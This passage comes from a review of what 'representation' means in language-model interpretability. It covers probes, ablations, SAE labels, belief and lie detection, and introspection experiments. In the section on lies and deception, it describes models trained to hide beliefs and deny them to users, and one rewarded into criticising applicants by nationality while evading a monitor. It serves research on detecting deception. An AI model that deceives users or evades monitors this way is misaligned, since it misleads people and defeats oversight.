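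Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that in machine learning, any intermediate activation can count as a representation. In this loose sense, every neural network has representations, even one with random weights, so calling an activation a representation makes no theoretical commitment and explains nothing.

Philosophers of cognitive science usually use "representation" to mean an internal state whose function is to carry information about something and to guide behaviour accordingly. Harding argues that many explanations of language models need this stronger sense. In one of her invented examples, BERT, an early Google language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation implies that some state of BERT stands for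 parts of speech, that BERT uses that state, and that the state was wrong in this case. Researchers cannot test whether the explanation is true without first deciding what these claims mean.

### Vehicle and content

In a map of Toronto, the vehicle is the paper and ink, and the content is the street layout they represent. In a neural network, the vehicle is usually a set of activations. Later layers respond only to the activation values, so the content can affect what those layers compute only through these values.

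It is easy to confuse a representation's vehicle with its content, as the different uses of "feature" showed. In the claim that a model represents French linearly, "linearly" describes the vehicle and "French" names the content.

One vehicle can also have several contents. In Harding's example, the same BERT activations carry both noun number (singular or plural) and the sentence's grammatical structure. Someone who changes the activations to alter noun number could accidentally scramble the grammatical structure, and would then wrongly attribute the effect on the output to noun number.

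A single activation vector carries no information by itself, just as a warning light carries none if it stays on whatever happens. Harding therefore treats the vehicle of representation as the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs. The activation (3, 4) can be a sign of French only if other languages tend to produce different activations.

### A network that stores more than it uses

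Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad y = h_1$$

A probe that reads the second unit recovers $x_2$ perfectly. In the terms of information theory, the activations carry one full bit about $x_2$:

$$I(h; x_2) = H(x_2) - H(x_2 \mid h) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

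Here $H(x_2)$ is the uncertainty about $x_2$ before observing the activations $h$, and $H(x_2 \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Setting $h_2$ to zero, or to a million, never changes the output. These three equations are the whole network, so no backup path masks its effect.

So "the network represents $x_2$" is true if it means that the activations carry information about $x_2$, but false if it means that the network has a state that guides its behaviour by standing for $x_2$. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the ways that the operations on it are sensitive to. This hidden layer can vary in two ways, but the output is sensitive to only one.

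If we added a second output that read $h_2$, the unit could become a representation in the stronger sense without itself changing. Whether a state represents something in that sense therefore depends on the rest of the network, so probing the state alone cannot show whether it does.

Information in the formal sense is also very easy to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, shows that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations. Processing a sentence can't add information about the property, and the assumption ensures that none is lost. The information can still become easier or harder to extract from one layer to the next. This is a reason to use simple probes to measure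 accessibility, although Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best available probe because they want to measure the total amount of information.

Real networks also keep information that they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained several small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, using about 70,000 pairs. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 81.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 81.1% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

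Much of the information probably came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues instead trained networks on the full dataset starting from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. In a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task.

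This is good evidence that a high probe score doesn't show what a network's training task requires. It is slightly weaker evidence that tense had no effect on the outputs, because a network's outputs can depend on information that doesn't help it with the task.

### What could fix the content

Even if a network clearly uses a state, it may be hard to say what the state represents. Suppose someone trains an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which nearly all the wolves but none of the huskies are standing in snow. One hidden unit is active whenever there is snow, and its activity pushes the output towards "wolf".

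If correlation determines content, the unit represents snow, because its activity follows snow most closely. The same idea is behind saying that smoke carries information about fire, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that it explains why probes seem relevant to representation. But correlation alone is not enough for representation, since a street map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock and doesn't represent that ink. Correlation also makes error hard to explain. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a false alarm would carry no such information. Other definitions of information avoid this problem.

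Another approach defines what a state represents by its effect on the output. When the unit is active, the later layers classify the image as a wolf, so on this view the unit represents wolves. But a unit in an untrained network could have the same effect by accident, and it seems odd to say that it would represent wolves too.

On a third view, content comes from structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances between places. A single unit that is either on or off has too little structure for this, so it would represent nothing. A whole layer might have enough, for instance if it placed similar breeds close together. Artiga (2024) explains that philosophers use this idea against sceptics about representation because it is supposed to identify processes that are hard to explain otherwise.

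The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. He holds that representations are internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and that interact in internal processes serving some task. According to Harding's summary of Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a system has such a task if natural selection or learning has stabilised the behaviour. Training kept our unit because it helped to label wolves, so the natural answer is again "wolf". Unlike the accidental unit in an untrained network, our unit has a function because of its history. Someone could still object that it helped only by detecting snow.

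Whether the unit represents snow or wolves matters when the network makes a mistake. Given a photograph of a husky in snow, the unit becomes active and the network answers "wolf". If the unit represents snow, it was right and the error came later, but if it represents wolves, the unit itself was wrong. Testing the unit on photographs of wolves on grass would show what it responds to, but two people could agree on every activation and still disagree about where the mistake occurred.

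Language models complicate the appeal to function. Harding points out that they usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks they weren't trained for. She avoids the problem by having the researcher specify a task first and asking what the model represents for that task.

### Three criteria and how to test them

Harding then proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

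- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Philosophers with otherwise different theories widely accept these conditions, though she doesn't offer them as a complete theory. Her main contribution is to turn each one into an experiment.

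Information is the easiest to test, because a probe that works on new examples is enough. If $L$ is the probe's average prediction loss, measured in bits, the information in the activations $h$ about a property $Z$ is at least

$$I(Z; h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the entropy of grammatical number, $H(Z)$, is 1 bit. A probe that predicts number with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. A probe with a high loss shows little, since a better probe might have a lower one.

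To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher reduces the information the activations carry about it, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should move the split towards 50–50. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its performance on the task might drop, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

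Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change should make every plausible probe for number less certain, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. No experiment can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so she treats these tests as ideals that real experiments approach to different degrees.

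To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts from a mistake. In the waltzes example, the researcher would alter BERT's activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gave a higher probability that the sentence was grammatical, that would support the claim that the original activations misrepresented the word. If the original activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be no wrong representation to correct.

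Most interpretability studies do not meet this criterion. Steering experiments often show that changing a state changes the output. They much less often show that correcting a state fixes an error, which would be better evidence that the state has the content a researcher has assigned to it.

### Removing one property without damaging others

*Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, was an influential attempt to test whether a language model uses the information present in its activations. They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the method into four checks. The property must be present, removing it must hurt performance, removing the same amount of random information must hurt less, and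 putting the property back should restore most of the lost performance.

Removing the properties clearly affected the model, so it was using at least some of the information it stored about them. But some properties mattered much more than others, and Hu and colleagues note that a probe's accuracy didn't reliably predict which ones.

To remove a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative null-space projection. This method trains a linear probe with direction $w$ and removes the part of each activation that lies along it:

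$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

It then trains another probe on what is left, and repeats the process until linear probes no longer work.

Harding objects that a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so later layers might be able to as well. Harding also objects that the projection may damage information about other properties, because the directions for different properties needn't be perpendicular.

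A small change to the two-unit network shows how serious the damage can be:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = h_1$$

The output still ignores $x_2$. The best linear probe for $x_2$ subtracts the first unit from the second, and projecting that direction away sets both units to their average, $x_1 + x_2/2$, so the output now depends on $x_2$. This average also correlates with $x_2$, so the next round removes it, which removes $x_1$ too and makes the output always zero. Anyone who saw only this collapse in performance would wrongly conclude that the network had been using $x_2$.

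The 2025 paper reproduced Elazar and colleagues' overall pattern and proposed two more precise ways to remove a property. Mean projection removes only the direction between the average activations for the property's two values. In this example those averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it sets the second unit to zero and does not change the output. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents every linear probe from detecting the property. Here it turns the activation into $(x_1, x_1)$, which also does not change the output. Both methods still assume that the network reads the property linearly. Harding accepts that even the older method can provide rough evidence of use.

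Removing information from a network tests whether the network needs it. Barez and colleagues contrast this with patching only the part of an activation that a probe has identified, which tests whether changing the information is enough to change the network's behaviour.

### The same problem in neuroscience

Long before interpretability researchers did, neuroscientists had to distinguish the information present in the brain from the information the brain uses. Hu and colleagues describe human studies in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people would categorise the object.

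Ideas about the vehicle also changed. Early researchers hoped that single selective cells would explain recognition. In 1967 Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells that would each respond to a familiar object, and others soon recorded from cells that responded to faces. Later work moved towards population codes, in which many cells carry information together. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues predicted the direction of a monkey's reach by combining the activity of many cells in its motor cortex, each of which responded to a wide range of directions. In a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task involved after excluding every cell that was selective by itself.

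This history resembles the move from single neurons to directions in artificial networks. Selective cells still matter alongside population codes, since stimulating or silencing face-selective areas affects how animals and people perceive faces. More recently, researchers have studied how the activity of whole populations changes over time and how other brain areas use it.

Neuroscience has no settled definition of "representation" for interpretability researchers to borrow, however. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery (2023) surveyed psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers and found them unsure which kinds of brain activity count as representations. The respondents tended to prefer plainer causal descriptions of how the brain responds to a stimulus.

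### Whether the word explains anything

Some philosophers have concluded that the word "representation" adds nothing. William Ramsey complained in 2017 that people treat almost any causal step between a network's input and output as a representation, and called this outlook "utterly vacuous". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that the loose sense is too weak but defends a stricter one. In this sense, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

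These conditions are close to Harding's, except that Yetman drops misrepresentation. An accurate map used upside down will reliably get a driver lost, while a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. Accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. However, Harding requires only that a state could be wrong, and both maps meet that condition.

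Other sceptics compare language models to enormous look-up tables, which match inputs to stored outputs without needing representations. Yetman says this is one way to read Emily Bender and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". The phrase could also just describe the task of predicting text, which wouldn't conflict with Yetman's view.

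A look-up table should fail on inputs that aren't in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman's main counterexample is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It made legal moves 99.99% of the time. After they retrained it on data with a quarter of the possible games missing, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on a test that included those games.

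Yetman also discusses an experiment on colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then tested it on another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. This changed little, to 36%, when they systematically altered the pairing of codes and names but preserved the relations between the colours. It fell to 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. The model seems to have relied on the relations between colours, as structural correspondence would predict, and not only on memorised pairs.

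Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can prove that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar street may have a map in her head, or may just have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. To tell the difference, we have to examine the internal process that produced the behaviour.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations to read whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. They then added a vector to the activations to switch a piece from one player to the other, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence of representation than a probe alone, because the output changed in a way that fits the proposed content. The choice of content also mattered, since only nonlinear probes had worked when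 Li and colleagues labelled the pieces black and white.

The argument is less successful at ruling out every rival explanation. One is that language models retrieve stored answers approximately, by grouping similar inputs. A translation system that had never seen "kitty" might match its letter pairs to those of "kitten" and answer "chaton". Yetman replies that such groups are themselves representations of the input. That may be right, but a model could then count as using representations while tracking only spelling. Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent, and whether those representations amount to belief or understanding.

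Yetman and Harding also disagree about whether a representation is specific to a task. Yetman prefers a general claim, because a map of Toronto should help to explain any journey across the city, not just one route. Othello-GPT gives some support to Harding's narrower approach. Late in a game, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model often computes its next move before it computes the board state. Its representation of the board can explain many of its earlier moves, but not a late move that it computed first.

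## Psychological names for what is found inside models

Othello-GPT's board state was fairly easy to name because anyone can compare it with a real board. Researchers also give parts of networks names like "deception", "belief" and "planning", which come from the way we describe people. A researcher who uses such a name takes on the usual commitments of a claim about representation, and also suggests that the network has something like a state of mind.

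The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about similar names in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers were naming procedures after what they hoped the code would do, such as UNDERSTAND. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and warned that they mislead readers and, above all, the programmer. He suggested renaming the procedure G0034 and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

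Interpretability researchers are in a better position than those programmers because they look at data before choosing a name, though how much better depends on which data they look at.

### How a dictionary entry gets its label

An SAE's dictionary can have millions of entries, so language models now write most of the labels. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), for neurons, and others have adapted it to SAEs:

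1. Run the network on a lot of text and record the entry's value on every token.
2. Pick a few passages where the value is highest.
3. Show them to a second language model, with the values marked, and ask what they have in common. Its answer is the label.
4. Give the label, without the values, to a language model and ask it to predict the entry's value on each token of some other passages.
5. Compare the predictions $\hat{a}$ with the real values $a$.

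The score is the correlation between the two:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, \hat{a})}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_{\hat{a}}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means they are no help. Most labels scored low at first. Of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000 got a label that scored at least 0.8.

A label with a perfect score may still be wrong. Suppose an entry has the values 8, 6, 0 and 0 on a report of a fraud, a scene where a spy lies, a recipe and a weather forecast. The labels "deception" and "crime and espionage" could both predict these values exactly. To choose between them, we would need a passage that involves deception but not crime or espionage, such as a story in which a child lies about a biscuit. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the same point about the Golden Gate Bridge entry in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding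 in Large Language Models*. If Templeton and colleagues had checked only that the entry responds to that bridge, it could have been an entry for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

The score also doesn't measure the entry's effect on the output, and even random networks can score well. It doesn't distinguish deception by the model from deception described in the text the model processes. An entry that responds to stories about liars would be labeled "deception" even in a model that never deceives anyone.

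### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) draws a distinction that helps describe what such a label leaves out. He distinguishes a concept, such as *war*, from a proposition, such as *a war has begun*, and both from an attitude to the proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

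These differences matter for safety. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, the concept *war* could be part of a belief that a war has begun or a goal of starting one. In both examples, the list of active SAE entries might look the same either way.

"Feature" is broad enough to cover all three and other things. One entry in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary is labelled "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, so the entry might reflect a habit of the model instead of a concept. It might also be part of an explicit goal to be sycophantic, but the published results don't settle this. He adds that Claude itself did much of the labelling, which he finds somewhat questionable.

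SAEs seem best suited to finding concepts. There are too many possible propositions for each to have its own dictionary entry, so a model presumably builds them out of parts. Chalmers cites Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and another probe to match them. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But the method works only for kinds of proposition chosen in advance, and it detects what the model represents as true, not its goals.

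### Looking for beliefs

Researchers have studied belief more than any other attitude. If a language model has beliefs, something inside it should distinguish the statements it takes to be true from those it takes to be false.

In their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, some true and some false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained the probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, where the probes classified statements fairly accurately.

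Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels. They gave the model each statement in two versions, one asserting it and one denying it, and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that make this quantity small:

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every statement.

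The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and then added "not" to the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell from 81–83% on scientific facts to 37–41% on the negated versions. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes were partly responding to it, but they still did worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

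The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences. More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would fix the general problem, because researchers can only train on statements whose truth is settled. For those statements, "true" is hard to distinguish from "true and easy to check online" or "believed by most Westerners".

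Burns and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Any property that belongs to exactly one sentence in each pair gives a perfect result. Being false is such a property, so if we swap 1 and 0 in all of a perfect probe's answers, the quantity above is still zero.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) with data that included negated and compound statements. They also prompted a model to label a statement true or false, moved its activations along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether the label changed. This intervention is better evidence that the model uses the direction. However, the direction for positive statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones, and one explanation they offered was that models may have no single feature for truth.

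Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, then proposed four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence. A model that believes "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also believe "the dog is to the left of the cup".
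- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

To illustrate the last criterion, they imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that suggests it was using the representation.

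A state can meet each of the four criteria to a greater or lesser degree. This seems right, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and it means that the question of whether a model has beliefs may not have a yes-or-no answer. Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, because a model could track truth differently for every subject, and researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no state in current models meets the criteria well enough, in which case they think talk of belief wouldn't be very useful.

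### Lies and deception

The question of belief has practical consequences because lying is commonly defined as saying something false while believing it to be false. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may be lying, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a reflex that involves no belief. A lie detector should flag only the first case.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. So they trained 13 new models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. They trained one to believe its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it denied knowing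 the user's gender.

Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 (guessing scores 0.5) on lies that a prompt had told the model to tell. On the 13 trained models, their median accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this is partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs could be read in that reasoning. The choice was hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires some way to detect what it believes.

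"Deception" is harder still, because it usually implies a goal as well as a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a stick insect, an opossum playing dead and a poker player who bluffs. All three mislead others, but only the poker player acts because of what the opponent will think. The paper applies this distinction to a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The model was rewarded for favouring some nationalities and penalised by a monitor for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a simple habit. Researchers would have to test how the model behaves when circumstances change to find out which, and Smith and colleagues think that for current models there may sometimes be no fact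 about which it is.

A lie detector could also miss deception that involves no lie. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Injected "thoughts"

"Introspection" is another psychological term, and the one most actively debated recently. A model's answers about its own states are weak evidence of introspection, because its training data contains many descriptions of people introspecting, which it could imitate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, therefore altered Claude's internal state, steering it with a vector for a word such as "bread" while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

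Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right word about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so the report couldn't have been based on the word appearing in its own output. The standard Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

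Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that dependence running through the model's earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, not just from a tendency to say a word such as "bread". He acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for this last condition.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 words. Qwen, the more successful model, reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right word in at most 14%. When it named a wrong word, it said "apple" three quarters of the time. Wrong guesses came earlier in its replies than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can notice that something is unusual without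 having reliable access to what it is, and that they get the right word later because the injection keeps pushing them towards it.

Their controls are also a reason to be cautious about saying that Qwen notices injections. At many layers, Qwen was about as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, injections led it to report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were still lower than the rate at which it reported its own injections. An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between reports about itself and reports about another model as evidence of "direct access". The two researchers lost confidence in this when they found that a longer prompt lowered Qwen's reports about itself as well.

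Other evidence suggests that models do have some access to what was injected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected earlier in a conversation. Identifying the concept perfectly would take $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made the concept more likely to come up without the model recognising it.

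In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how one open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injections. Some transcoder features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would make the model answer "no". Naming the injected concept relies on largely separate parts of the network. These findings rule out the idea that injections just push the model towards "yes" along a single direction.

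A mechanism can be complicated without being introspective. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The message would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but few people would call this self-awareness. They also used an odd prompt, with no injection, to push models towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even after being told to distinguish this from an injection. Singh and colleagues think the models are detecting that something is odd, and that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests more than the evidence supports. A later paper, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), responds that detecting an anomaly could be the first stage of introspection. That is possible, but the later stages would need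 separate evidence.

### Intentions and emotions

Lindsey also writes about intentions. In one experiment, he inserted the word "bread" as Claude's answer to an unrelated question, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. He describes this as recalling a prior intention. A plainer description is that the model's judgement about its answer depends partly on its earlier activations.

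Lindsey is more careful about emotions. In some trials, such as those with vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Claude's output included claims of an emotional response. Lindsey says that the experiment wasn't designed to check these claims and that they may be made up. Only the detection of the injection and the name of the concept count as verified. He calls the models' awareness "functional", says it is highly unreliable, and takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience. He puts "thoughts" in quotation marks, though his abstract uses "intentions" without them.

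These qualifications are clear, but a reader who sees only the title won't see them.

### Why use such names at all

One good reason to use a psychological name is that researchers can derive predictions from it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Before it wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. If this was planning, suppressing "rabbit" should have changed the whole line and not just its last word. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Arbitrary labels for the features, such as G0034 and G0035, wouldn't have suggested this experiment.

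Using numbers instead of names would also make it harder to check a model for signs of danger, because nobody could search a dictionary of 34 million entries without some idea of which ones to look at. Chalmers argues that to understand an AI system, we need to know its goals and its model of the world, whatever we call them. He suggests a weaker sense of these words that doesn't require a mind, in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

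Using psychological words in a sense that would also apply to a thermostat avoids the argument about whether machines have minds, but it also removes much of the reason to find the names alarming or reassuring. If a model has the goal of deceiving people only in the sense that a thermostat has a goal, we can't assume that it will plan ahead, hide evidence of what it did or try again when it fails, and each of these has to be tested separately.

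How much an imprecise name matters depends on what people do with it. Cooney and colleagues point out that a "lie detector" that actually responds to misbehaviour in general could still be useful to an auditor who has other evidence. The same detector would be a poor basis for saying, with 95% confidence, that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal.

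## Disputes that turned partly on the meaning of a word

Imprecise words can also start arguments between researchers who accept the same results. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers offers a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal, which roughly means that the two sides agree about the relevant facts and disagree only about how to describe them.

His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but never gets behind it. Once people say what they mean by "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

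Chalmers's test has three steps:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Using the words that remain, look for a claim that the two sides still disagree about and that was part of the original argument.
3. If there is such a claim, the dispute isn't wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

Many disputes are partly about a word and partly about facts. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about its size and orbit once they stop using the word "planet". But two people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer may still disagree about whether he used the knife, even if they avoid the word "murderer".

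The test's result depends on who is arguing, because the same sentence can express a disagreement about facts between two people and one about words between two others. A remaining disagreement about how people should use the banned word doesn't count. The test can fail when a language has no other way to state the disagreement, as with someone whose only moral word is "good". This is rarely a problem in interpretability, where researchers can nearly always restate the disagreement in terms of activations, interventions and outputs.

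The test is easy to overuse. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because the charge implies that careful people have been arguing about nothing.

### Whether a circle is linear

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The first version, from 2024, had the blunter title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*.

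Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They also needed to rule out that a two-dimensional shape was just two simpler features, such as latitude and longitude, which could be roughly independent. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. For the days of the week, even the best rotation left two coordinates that shared about 0.95 bits of information, where independent coordinates would share none.

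To see why one direction isn't enough, we can number the days from Monday = 0 and put day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Monday has a value of 1 on the first coordinate, while Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of about 0.62, so Tuesday and Sunday can't be distinguished along this direction. Some other directions give all seven days different values, but no straight line can keep the days evenly spaced in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. Engels and colleagues report evidence from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months, for example to work out which day is two days after Monday.

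Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, replied in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He admitted that the definition of a linear representation in *Toy Models* had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now used "linear" only for the mathematical claim, which has two parts:

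- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, the network adds their vectors together.
- **Intensity as scaling:** when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

A circle can satisfy both. Suppose $u(\theta)$ is the point on the circle for a particular day, and $w$ is the direction of some unrelated feature. The activation could then be

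$$h = a\,u(\theta) + b\,w$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the intensities. Changing the day changes the angle $\theta$, and changing the intensity changes only the length. The data seem to fit this. Engels and colleagues found that the direction in which the activations varied most was usually an "intensity" direction, which appeared as the radius of the circle, so they suggest that the whole shape is more like a cone.

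Olah thought mathematical linearity mattered much more than the number of dimensions. Most interpretability work can continue with small changes if some features have several dimensions, but he wrote that "it's back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling fail.

Engels and colleagues agreed and changed their title accordingly. In a footnote to the final version, they explain that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace, but non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

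Without the word "linear", both sides accept that the days of the week lie on a circle and that one direction can't capture it, and neither says that the circle breaks the rules about addition and scaling. The dispute was therefore verbal. Engels and colleagues' first title was correct if linear features have to be single directions, as *Toy Models* seemed to say.

### What the circles left open

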